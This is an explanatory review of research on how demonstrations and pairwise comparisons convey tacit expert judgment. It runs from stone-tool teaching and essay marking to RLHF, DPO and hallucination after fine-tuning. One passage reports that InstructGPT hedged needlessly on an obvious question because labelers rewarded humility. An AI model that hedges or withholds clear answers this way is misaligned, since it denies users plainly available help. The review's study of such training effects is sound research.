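| Verbal teaching | 73% | 10 | 23.6 |

Learners who only watched did better on all six measures than those who studied the finished flakes (reverse engineering), but the differences were small and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence that watching helped. Basic teaching, which used no words or deliberate gestures, clearly raised the share of usable flakes. Verbal teaching roughly tripled the number of usable flakes per blow compared with reverse engineering.

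The benefits of teaching faded as each learner taught the next. By the fifth person in a chain, taught groups performed about as poorly as untaught ones. Talk about the striking angle soon became inaccurate, while advice about which edge to hit lasted longer.

Five minutes is a short time to learn a skill that takes years to master, and Morgan and colleagues accept that watching might show a benefit over a longer period. They suggest that it did so little here because the blow is so fast that an observer can hardly see the angle or the exact point of impact. This explanation does not apply directly to written work, because every word of a handover note stays on the page and a model trained on it can use all of them.

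In *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018) divided 71 students into four groups that received no instruction, speech alone, gesture alone, or both. On average, 15 percent of the stone flakes were usable with no instruction, 19 percent with speech, 27 percent with gesture and 30 percent with both. The speech group did not do significantly better than the uninstructed group on any of four measures, and adding speech to gesture made no significant difference either. This is a reason to doubt that rules put into words are enough to teach a manual skill, although two of the groups had only 10 or 11 members.

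The two teams disagree about the value of adding speech to gesture. Morgan and colleagues found strong evidence of a benefit when they considered all six measures together, but Cataldo and colleagues emphasize that no single measure showed a significant benefit. Both experiments still suggest that learners gain more from a tutor who responds to them or directs their attention than from one who only performs or only talks.

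It is unclear which part of basic teaching made the difference. Tutors in that condition could improve the demonstration by slowing down and turning toward the learner, but they could also correct mistakes by moving the learner's fingers. No condition gave learners corrections without ever letting them see the tutor work.

### The parts of an apprenticeship

Traditional apprenticeships combine the same ingredients over several years. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a 1987 report by Allan Collins, Brown and Newman that became a book chapter in 1989, analyzes how they fit together. Allan Collins is an education researcher, not the sociologist who studied lasers. The report draws on the anthropologist Jean Lave's description of a tailor's shop in West Africa and proposes adapting apprenticeship methods to reading, writing and mathematics.

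An apprenticeship begins with modeling, in which the apprentice watches the master do the whole task, usually many times. The apprentice then tries it with the master's guidance, which is called coaching. Coaching includes scaffolding, the reminders and practical help that let a beginner do a task they could not yet do alone. For instance, a master tailor might mark where to cut. As the apprentice improves, the master gradually helps less, which is called fading.

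Two further steps matter especially when the skill is mental. In articulation, learners put their reasoning into words so that the teacher can find mistakes in it. In reflection, they compare their performance with an expert's to find the differences. A student doctor might write a handover note, explain why it contains no warning, and compare it with a senior doctor's note for the same patient.

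Mental skills need these extra steps because the expert's work is hidden. An apprentice tailor can see every cut and stitch, and can usually trace a badly fitting sleeve back to one of them, but a pupil who reads a good essay sees none of the planning behind it. Allan Collins and colleagues argue that pupils fail to learn to write from the good writing they read because they do not know how a writer produces it, for example by considering what the reader already knows. Similarly, the finished handover notes that a model learns from contain the warnings but not the doctor's reasons for including them in some cases and leaving them out in others.

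Watching also makes later corrections more useful. Lave says it gives apprentices an idea of the whole task before they attempt it, and Allan Collins and colleagues add that this idea helps apprentices understand the master's hints. DemPref, a method for training robots, likewise began with a demonstration and used it to choose the comparisons. If demonstrations and corrections work together this way, it may not be possible to tell how much an apprentice learns from each.

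One of the report's examples of success is a method of teaching reading that Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown published in 1984. The teacher and pupils take turns leading the discussion. After each paragraph, the leader asks a question about it, summarizes it, predicts what comes next and clears up anything difficult. Pupils see the teacher do this and then get help when they try it themselves. The method raised scores on comprehension tests, especially among weak readers. But the pupils received both demonstrations and coaching, so the higher scores do not show which was responsible.

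The long success of apprenticeship in general likewise shows that people can acquire tacit judgment from experts, but not that they acquire it from demonstrations. Even if apprentices learned mostly from corrections, that would not settle whether pairwise comparisons could teach the same judgment, because a correction usually contains more information than a comparison. A master who says "this seam is too tight" identifies the fault, and one who unpicks the seam and sews it again gives another demonstration. A judge who only picks the better of two garments does not identify a fault or show how to fix it.

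### Showing and doing

The payments in the stone tool experiment discouraged demonstrators from teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) examined how much difference intending to teach makes. Someone cooking chicken for dinner routinely washes their hands after handling the raw meat. To teach a beginner, they might make sure the beginner sees them wash thoroughly, which signals that raw chicken can contaminate other food.

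The researchers expressed this difference mathematically. Let $P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R)$ be the probability that someone with goals $R$ takes path $j$ when nobody needs to learn from it. An observer who sees the path can work backwards to the goals with Bayes' rule:

$$P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j) = \frac{P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

Here $P(R)$ is how likely the observer thought each goal was beforehand. A person who is showing anticipates this inference and favors paths that lead the observer to the right answer:

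$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

The larger $\alpha$ is, the more strongly the demonstrator favors the most informative path. Suppose there are two equally short routes, one over white tiles known to be safe and one over orange tiles that may not be. If the orange tiles are safe, someone who is just doing the task takes each route half the time. If they are dangerous, that person takes the white route 95 percent of the time. An observer who starts with no opinion will be 91 percent sure that orange is safe after seeing the orange route, but only 34 percent sure after seeing the white one. A person who wants to show that orange is safe therefore takes the orange route 72.5 percent of the time if $\alpha$ is 1, and 87 percent of the time if it is 2.

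People behaved much as the model predicted. In one experiment, 60 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers paid half of them for reaching the right goal and the other half according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves. When one route could make the goal clearer, the people paid for their partner's performance took it an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for those paid for reaching the goal.

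In a second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid in which orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or subtract points. The researchers told them which colors were safe. Participants who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were showing wandered over several safe colors and sometimes looped back and forth between them. The showing group revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others, but won no fewer points. When the researchers gave both sets of paths to a standard algorithm that infers goals from behavior, it inferred the values of the colors more accurately from the showing paths, even though it assumed that everyone was simply doing the task.

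Records of ordinary work show what experts did, but may not show why. A doctor may leave a contingency out of a handover note because the night doctor already knows the patient, and the note will look the same as if the doctor had forgotten it. Expert tutors' recorded replies to pupils have the same limitation, because the tutors are trying to teach mathematics, not how to tutor. Such records can still reveal a norm, but a learner may need many of them, including cases where following the norm makes a visible difference. Experts who write demonstrations for training can choose those cases.

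Deliberate demonstrations have a drawback for supervised fine-tuning, which copies behavior without inferring goals and has no term in its loss for the demonstrator's intention to convey something. A person who sees someone loop between two safe colors can conclude that both are safe and then take the direct route, but a model fine-tuned on those paths would learn to loop. Likewise, if doctors who know they are writing examples put a contingency in every note to emphasize that contingencies matter, the model will learn to put one in every note. In later work on communicative demonstration, Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that repetition and exaggeration have special meaning only if the observer understands that the actor is trying to convey something.

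Experts can also emphasize only what they know is important. The participants in the grid experiments knew exactly which colors they had to teach. Checkhov could have drawn attention to greasing the thread, but not to a habit whose importance nobody had recognized. Such a habit might be easier to find in a record of Checkhov's normal work than in a lesson designed to teach the technique.

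## Essay marking: comparisons that capture unwritten standards

Sadler observed that teachers usually recognize good writing more easily than they can describe it. Some examiners have therefore tried comparative judgment, in which a teacher or examiner reads two pieces of students' work and decides which is better, without a marking scheme. A statistical model then turns many such decisions into a score for each piece. Nobody writes a model answer, so if the scores reflect standards that a marking scheme leaves out, the comparisons alone have conveyed them.

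### From Thurstone to adaptive pairing

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the underlying theory in 1927 and suggested using it to measure the quality of work such as handwriting samples and children's drawings. A strict judge and a lenient one will give the same essay different marks. If both compare it with a second essay, they can still agree on which is better, because each judge's strictness affects both essays equally and cancels out. Thurstone's model used the normal distribution. Later researchers switched to a version with the same form as the Bradley-Terry model.

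Alastair Pollitt, an assessment researcher, proposed in 2004 that comparative judgment could replace marking. *Comparative judgement for assessment* (Pollitt, 2012) describes the method as a return to an older practice, since examiners began giving numerical marks only about two centuries ago, when student numbers grew. Pollitt worked with a team at Goldsmiths, University of London. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) recounts the team's history. In an early trial, six judges shared 20 portfolios of students' work around a table and kept having to wait for one that another judge was reading. Putting the portfolios online solved this.

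It did not solve the problem of numbers. A later trial had 357 design portfolios, which make more than 60,000 possible pairs. Pollitt's adaptive version reduces the work by using earlier results to choose the next pairs:

1. In the first round, the software pairs the portfolios at random.
2. For the next few rounds it works like a Swiss chess tournament, pairing portfolios that have won equally often.
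3. It then estimates a score for every portfolio, pairs those with similar scores, and updates the estimates after each round.

Comparisons between closely matched portfolios are more informative because their results are harder to predict. If the first portfolio has probability $p$ of winning, the information from the comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. The Goldsmiths software aimed for odds of about two to one, which gives roughly 90 percent of the maximum information and still let judges tell the two portfolios apart. The 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6 percent of the possible total.

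### How far the rankings can be trusted

Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, tried the method on 564 exam essays about river flooding. The 23 judges were geography teachers and examiners. They had official statements of what matters in geography, but no marking scheme, and typically took a little over two minutes per pair. After 3,519 comparisons, the essays' scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical error of 0.81. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is not due to error, was therefore

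$$1 - \frac{0.81^2}{4.96^2} \approx 0.97$$

When two examiners marked answers to a similar question, their marks had a correlation of only 0.59. But that is the correlation between single marks, while each essay's score in the comparison study was based on about 12 decisions.

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, an exam organization, suspected that adaptive pairing was producing such high figures. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that the method can produce a reliability above 0.8 even from random data. If judges decided by coin toss, some essays would win their first few comparisons by luck, and the software would then pair them with other lucky winners. They would win about half of those comparisons, as the model predicts for good essays facing each other, so their scores would stay high. With random pairing, they would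 soon lose to ordinary essays and their scores would fall.

Adaptive pairing can also inflate reliability when the judges are real people. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reported an adaptive study of English essays with an apparent reliability of 0.97. When judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, reliability was 0.82. A separate study with non-adaptive pairing had a reliability of 0.70, yet its scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

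Kimbell reports that the company running the Goldsmiths software investigated and accepted the criticism. In 2018 its researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, recommended that the software pair work of less similar quality and run for at least 12 to 15 rounds before anyone trusts the reliability figure. Bramley agreed that this would stop the figure from being inflated, and that about 20 rounds could give a genuine reliability above 0.9. But he asked whether adaptive pairing was worth using, since random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more judging. Kimbell answers that moderate adaptivity still saves work.

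Across 49 comparative judgment assessments, reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Each geography essay appeared in about 12.5 comparisons, so the essays' true reliability was probably well below 0.97.

A more direct test is to have two separate groups judge the same work. Kimbell cites two mathematics studies in which the groups' rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87. For International Baccalaureate essays on the theory of knowledge, the correlation was only 0.64, although the software had calculated a reliability of 0.95. Experts' comparisons therefore reflect a good deal of shared judgment, though the amount varies by subject.

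### What the judges were looking for

Judges could also agree for bad reasons, such as a shared liking for neat handwriting. Whitehouse and Pollitt let their judges, who were geographers, type a few words after each decision. Many comments used terms from the official objectives, such as "knowledge" and "understanding". Several judges also praised an essay's argument, although neither "argue" nor "argument" appears in the marking scheme. These judges were applying a standard that the scheme left out, but they could name it when invited to comment.

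Lesterhuis, van Daal and colleagues studied such explanations in more detail in *When teachers compare argumentative texts* (2018). They asked 27 Flemish teachers to compare argumentative texts by 135 students and to explain each choice. Of the 596 explanations, 61 percent mentioned organization and 59 percent mentioned argument. Only about 1 percent relied solely on matters such as spelling, referencing and layout. The researchers also split the explanations into 2,054 separate points, of which 19 percent repeated the wording of the official goals, 74 percent rephrased or elaborated on them, and 6 percent went beyond them. In *Validity of comparative judgement to assess academic writing* (2019), judges of academic papers likewise relied mainly on the official description of the skill but added criteria from their own expertise, some judges more than others.

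These explanations are encouraging, but they are poor evidence about tacit judgment because judges can report only the reasons they can put into words. Judges may also leave out reasons they would rather not give, and comparisons convey prejudices as readily as professional norms. In a 1996 study of videotaped speaking tests, Pollitt and a colleague found that candidates' attractiveness and nationality had influenced the judges to some extent.

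Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested whether comparing essays reveals anything that marking misses. They used 150 English essays that 16 examiners had compared in random pairs and 17 others had marked in the usual way. For each pair in the comparison study, they took the marks that one of the 17 had given the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. Scores built from these artificial comparisons predicted the students' results in other English assessments about as well as scores from the real ones. The benefit of comparative judgement came from combining many decisions and adjusting for differences between examiners. Seeing two essays side by side had apparently not improved the examiners' judgment.

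The comparison scores also had a correlation of 0.80 with the average of the 17 marks. Because of error in the comparisons, the highest correlation to expect was about 0.85, even if both methods measured exactly the same thing. The comparisons are therefore unlikely to have detected much that the marks missed. The marking scheme may still have left out something that mattered. Kimbell quotes the education researcher Dylan Wiliam's view that examiners agree because they "already have in their minds a notion of the required standard", and they may use that notion when they mark as well as when they compare.

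In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) question the claim that the method is valid because it pools experts' views. According to a response published by Loughborough University, they object that students sometimes produce rankings similar to the experts', and that researchers often remove judges who disagree with the rest. The Loughborough researchers largely agree that expert judgment alone is a weak basis for major reforms. If students rank essays much as experts do, the rankings may capture little tacit knowledge that only experts have. And if only a few judges have noticed a subtle fault, removing those who disagree with the rest could remove the judgment the exercise was meant to capture.

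### Lawyers and language models as judges

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the method on legal work written by AI. They recruited 51 lawyers to assess drafts for 30 tasks, such as revising a contract clause or preparing questions for a client. For each task, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had been told to write an excellent draft, a good one and an intermediate one. On some tasks a lawyer compared the three drafts in pairs, and on others the lawyer scored each draft against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria written by legal experts.

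| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the lawyer favored the draft meant to be better (chance is 50%) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation between the lawyers' combined ranking and the intended one | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The two accuracy figures for comparisons are consistent. A single choice by a lawyer was wrong a third of the time, but each task had about 50 choices, and together they nearly always ranked the three levels correctly.

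One explanation is that lawyers recognize qualities, such as persuasive force, that a rubric omits. Yang and colleagues consider this possible but say their design cannot establish it. Comparisons also helped inexperienced lawyers, who should have less tacit judgment to contribute, and the advantage was smallest among the most senior. The better drafts were also usually longer. After regenerating the weaker drafts so that they were usually the longer ones, the researchers estimated that about 66 percent of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better draft was associated with length. Some of that preference may be legitimate, since a thorough legal answer often needs more words.

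The drafts are also limited evidence about unwritten standards because the researchers created them with instructions to a model that named six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. These differences had already been put into words, so a rubric based on the same six qualities might have detected them. The supplied rubrics often missed them, and drafts of different levels got the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time.

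Language models can also do the judging. Yang and colleagues tested eight, and all of them identified the better draft more often by comparing than by scoring. But when one of them, GPT-5.4, and the lawyers both used comparisons, their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.38. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, found that language model judges are often inconsistent and vary in reliability from task to task. They extend the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each judge's reliability along with the scores, using only the comparisons. *LCES* (2025) scores essays by having a language model compare each pair twice, to counter its bias toward one position. The model also receives a scoring rubric, so the comparisons don't rely on unwritten standards alone.

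### What student essays provide

Comparative judgment can capture an unwritten standard because students' work already varies in how well it meets that standard. The 564 geography essays came from a typical range of candidates, and some argued well while others barely argued at all. If one essay in ten weighed the two kinds of flood defense against each other, about 630 of 3,519 random pairs would differ on that point. Exam essays therefore give good coverage only of standards that some students already meet.

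Examiners also only need to rank the essays in front of them. A student who learns that their essay came 212th out of 564 knows where it stands, but not how to write a better one. A language model can improve from scores alone because it can make thousands of attempts, but a student who writes a few essays a term can't learn that way.

Some teachers have tried using comparative judgement as a lesson, with students as the judges. Kimbell argues that choosing between real work and explaining the choice helps students work out what they mean by "good". Palisse, King and MacLean (2022), in *Comparative judgement and the hierarchy of students’ choice criteria*, noted that nobody had yet shown whether judging helps students learn. If it does, the comparisons may not be the only reason, because students also read many essays as they judge, and the better ones can serve as demonstrations.

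### Chick sexing

Learning from verdicts is easier when the skill is judging. Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching, before paying to feed the males. Professional chick sexers do this by briefly exposing a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent. They can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 percent accuracy. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that in many cases they say they have no idea how they decide. One recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

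For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professional chick sexers about their training. They had learned by sorting live chicks while experts checked their decisions, and none recalled seeing a simple diagram of what to look for. They estimated that they took about two and a half months to reach 95 percent accuracy and two to six years to reach their peak. The experts told trainees whether they had classified each chick correctly, rather than comparing pairs of chicks, and anyone in doubt could cut the bird open and check.

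The researchers then tried to put the skill into words. They asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the important part of each of 18 photographs. Comparing the circled areas, they noticed that the bump was usually rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. They turned this into a page of illustrated instructions that took about a minute to read.

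Novices classified 60.5 percent of the photographs correctly before reading the page of instructions and 84 percent afterward. A group that took the test twice without instructions did not improve. The five professionals scored 72 percent. After reading the instructions, the novices also tended to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy across the 18 photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

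Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that the novices, after a minute of training, could match the professionals at work, which also requires skilled handling. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and the professionals were used to live birds, whose bumps they could press to see the shape more clearly. But much of what sexers had learned from months of verdicts could be put into words, even though many could not explain their own decisions. Some already called males "round" and females "pointy", and an outsider worked out a rule by asking an expert where to look. An expert's inability to state a rule is therefore weak evidence that no rule exists.

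The rule did not cover everything. The instructed novices would have scored about 90 percent if the photographs had shown each type as often as it occurs among real chicks. One hatchery in the 1960s paid one cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97 percent of the time to earn anything. Professionals spent most of their later training learning rare types in which the usual difference is hard to see. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that trainees could learn these types much faster from an album of pictures with the telling features marked than by waiting years for enough rare chicks to hatch.

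## Summaries and instructions: where comparisons improved on demonstrations

Unlike examiners and chick sexers, who only have to judge, a language model has to write. Two OpenAI experiments, published in 2020 and 2022, found that training on people's choices between responses could make a model write better than training on demonstrations alone. The models are long out of date, and neither experiment used professional experts, but these experiments are the best-known evidence in favor of comparisons.

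### Summaries of forum posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fine-tuned models on 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its poster. They then paid freelance labelers to choose the better of two summaries of the same post, fitted a reward model to 64,832 of these choices, and trained the fine-tuned models further by reinforcement learning.

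Labelers preferred the summaries of a comparison-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had learned only from the posters' summaries, the rate was 43 percent. For a comparison-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 65 percent even after the researchers adjusted for the model's longer summaries.

One reason is that the posters' summaries were weak demonstrations by the labelers' standard. Labelers judged how well a summary conveyed the post to someone who could not read it, but Reddit users write for people who have the post in front of them. The researchers found a similar mismatch in a popular set of news summaries, which labelers rated below the first three sentences of each article. Of 20 summaries that did especially badly, 13 left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in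 the article. These summaries came from the "highlights" on news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline, so like the Reddit summaries, they may have been good demonstrations of a different task.

The comparisons conveyed some judgment that nobody had fully put into words. The labelers' instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. But they gave no firm rules for trading one quality off against another, a skill labelers would "pick up through practice and feedback". During training, labelers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The reward model had to learn the balance between qualities from the labelers' choices alone.

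The reward model learned much of the labelers' judgment about summaries. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8 percent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1 percent of the time. But the model had learned to favor length too much. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model chose the edited version only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for people.

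The experiment cannot show that demonstrations would have failed to convey the same balance, because no model learned from summaries the labelers wrote. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have spent as much labeler time on high-quality demonstrations as on comparisons, but they considered this too expensive. The comparisons took thousands of hours to collect, while the demonstrations were summaries that posters had already written.

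Reinforcement learning started from a model already trained on the posters' summaries, and about 28,000 of the 64,832 comparison pairs included one of those summaries. The result is therefore that demonstrations followed by comparisons beat demonstrations alone when the demonstrators were forum users.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) suggests that imitation works better when the examples are better. The researchers had a model revise its summaries in response to 100 pieces of written human feedback, kept the best revisions, and fine-tuned on them. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a margin of 5 points, but when the two models were compared directly, evaluators preferred the one trained on revisions 57 percent of the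 time.

### InstructGPT

The second experiment used better demonstrators. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted GPT-3, a model trained to continue internet text, to follow users' instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they recognized potentially harmful responses. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts, some of which they had also written, and ranked model responses to about 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 in the same steps as the 2020 experiment and called the result InstructGPT.

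Each ranking covered four to nine responses, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The 33,000 prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, though those from the same prompt overlap heavily.

The labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest model trained only on demonstrations in 73.4 percent of cases. They chose it over GPT-3 in 85 percent of cases, and over GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt containing examples in 71 percent. Only the 73.4 percent figure helps show what comparisons added, because GPT-3 had been trained on neither demonstrations nor comparisons.

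Weak demonstrators are a less likely explanation for this advantage, because the same team wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. Its members may still have recognized better responses than they could write, as people often do. But the comparison stage also used more prompts and about 12 times as much computing as fine-tuning on the demonstrations. No model was trained further on additional demonstrations with a matching amount of computing. The model trained on demonstrations also benefited indirectly from the comparisons, since the researchers used the reward model to choose its best version.

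Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences to those who had. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their own labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the excluded group 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they had learned from. The comparisons had therefore captured preferences shared beyond the labelers who made them.

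The comparisons did not necessarily capture a standard that the labelers held independently. The researchers wrote the instructions for both the demonstrations and the comparisons, and answered labelers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Much of the agreement could come from this explicit guidance. Since both kinds of data followed it, the experiment provides little evidence about which conveys an unwritten norm better.

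When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and discussed the cannonball's size, weight and density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Labelers may therefore have preferred hedged answers, which taught the reward model to favor hedging even where the answer was obvious. A practitioner's tacit judgment would include knowing when not to hedge, and the comparisons did not reliably convey that.

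### Why comparisons can help without adding information

The comparisons in both experiments may have given the model new information about what people wanted, but a reward model can improve a language model even when it adds no information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* by using the same comparisons both for ordinary DPO and to train a reward model, which they then used to score fresh responses. They did not compare demonstrations with comparisons, but their explanation applies to the OpenAI experiments because those also used a reward model.

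In theory, training a reward model first should gain nothing over fitting the language model directly to the comparisons. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the fresh responses it scores carry no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, both methods produce the same language model. In the simplest version of the proof, the algebra behind DPO makes the best language model's log-probabilities for two responses differ by exactly as much as their reward scores, so the language model and the reward model predict the same choices. If the reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible, so does the language model derived from it, and fitting the language model directly would have given the same result. The proof assumes that the two kinds of model can express the same set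 of preferences and that training finds the best solution. It holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the task.

A related result concerns demonstrations. Developers can turn a demonstration into a comparison by marking the expert's response as better than one the model has just written. Swamy and colleagues showed that, for a simple version of this method, the average training step is identical to SFT. The extra term pushes down the log-probability of the model's own responses, but its average effect is zero because the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1:

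$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to change the model's parameters to raise the quantity that follows. In this case, calling the expert's response "better" adds nothing to the demonstration.

In practice, using a reward model did help. Swamy and colleagues trained models on the Reddit comparisons from the 2020 experiment. For the second route, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The training was otherwise the same. With GPT-4o as the judge, this worked better than DPO on the human comparisons, and it even improved a model already trained on those comparisons with DPO.

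Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn to judge from fewer examples. Training against the reward model then limits the search to language models that do well by a simple standard, while direct training has to search through many other models that fit the data equally well. In their example of a maze, learning to navigate directly from examples requires seeing the right direction at every junction, but learning what counts as success only requires seeing that people prefer routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall.

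This account predicts that the benefit should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this along with rival explanations:

| Change to the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Training on smaller and smaller parts of the comparisons | Using a reward model kept an advantage of 10 to 12 points over DPO |
| Taking all pairs from the SFT model and having GPT-4o choose the winners | The reward model still improved a model already trained by DPO |
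| Having the reward model judge summaries for nearly three times as many prompts | Almost no further gain |
| Asking for two-word summaries | The gain shrank to about 1 point at most |
| Scoring summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a human-written one | No gain |

Two-word summaries are almost as easy to write as to judge. In the word-matching test, a judge needs to know the human-written summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The results fit the explanation, but they come from one kind of task, and a model did the judging.

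Professional norms may differ in how much easier they are to judge than to follow. It is easy to check whether a handover note puts the most urgent patient first. Judging whether the note omits a necessary warning may be nearly as hard as writing it, because the judge has to work out what could go wrong with the patient.

Swamy and colleagues note that the same argument also applies to demonstrations if a learner first infers what the expert was aiming for and then practices against that standard, instead of copying the expert's words. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, cites a theoretical result by Setlur and colleagues that supports this view. When experts solve a task in varied ways, the shortfall from imitating them shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of examples. *Learn from What We HAVE* puts the shortfall with a learned judge at one over the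 number of examples. With 100 times as much data, the first shortfall would fall to a tenth at best and the second to a hundredth. SFT may therefore waste information that demonstrations contain.

Later theory has narrowed the claim. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice between training a reward model and using DPO depends on which model is too limited for its task. If the reward model can express the true standard but the language model cannot reproduce the ideal behavior, using a reward model does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well, because it doesn't rely on a distorted score. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter language model, and a small reward model might well miss a subtle standard.

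Shi and colleagues also constructed a task in which only a few features, $k$ out of $d$, matter. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$, while a reward model designed to look for a few relevant features can have an error of roughly $k \log d / n$. If 5 out of 1,000 features matter, DPO would need about 30 times as many comparisons, ignoring constant factors. Many professional norms might be like this, with only a few details that matter among hundreds. But *DDO-RM* (2026) cautions that the strongest results of this kind come from stylized examples.

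*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier researchers also got much stronger results from iterative DPO than from DPO on a fixed set of pairs. But Zhao and colleagues point out that even methods that keep collecting new pairs are still limited by what the learner produces.

### When the expert knows more than the model

Demonstrations can teach a model to make things up when experts draw on knowledge that the model lacks. For example, a doctor who has examined a patient might write, "He drinks heavily, so watch for withdrawal", when the prompt contains only test results. SFT raises the probability of that sentence even though the model can't know that the patient drinks, so the model may learn to invent drinking histories. This would violate the professional norm that the doctor followed, which is to report only what one knows.

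An early sign of the problem came from open models trained to imitate ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that this training improved the models' style and instruction following, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble seeing the difference. Comparisons by such workers would not have corrected the fault either, because a judge has to know that a confident answer is wrong to mark it down.

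Several researchers, including John Schulman, who worked on InstructGPT, had conjectured that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short-answer factual questions. They asked the model each question many times with different example prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on various mixtures of known and unknown facts.

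The model learned the unknown facts slowly. As it did, it began to get other questions wrong, including ones it had previously answered correctly. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy on new questions fell from a peak of 43.0 percent to 38.8 percent after long training. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage.

The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Correct answers fell from 43 percent of all questions to about 36 percent, but wrong answers fell from 57 percent to about 22 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and in a handover note it is usually much worse.

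*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect in newer models but explained it differently. The researchers invented place names such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and trained a model to assign each one to a country. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. With a million invented names, accuracy on facts the model had known fell by 39 points. With random codes instead of names, accuracy fell by no more than 4 points, although the model had learned just as many unfamiliar facts.

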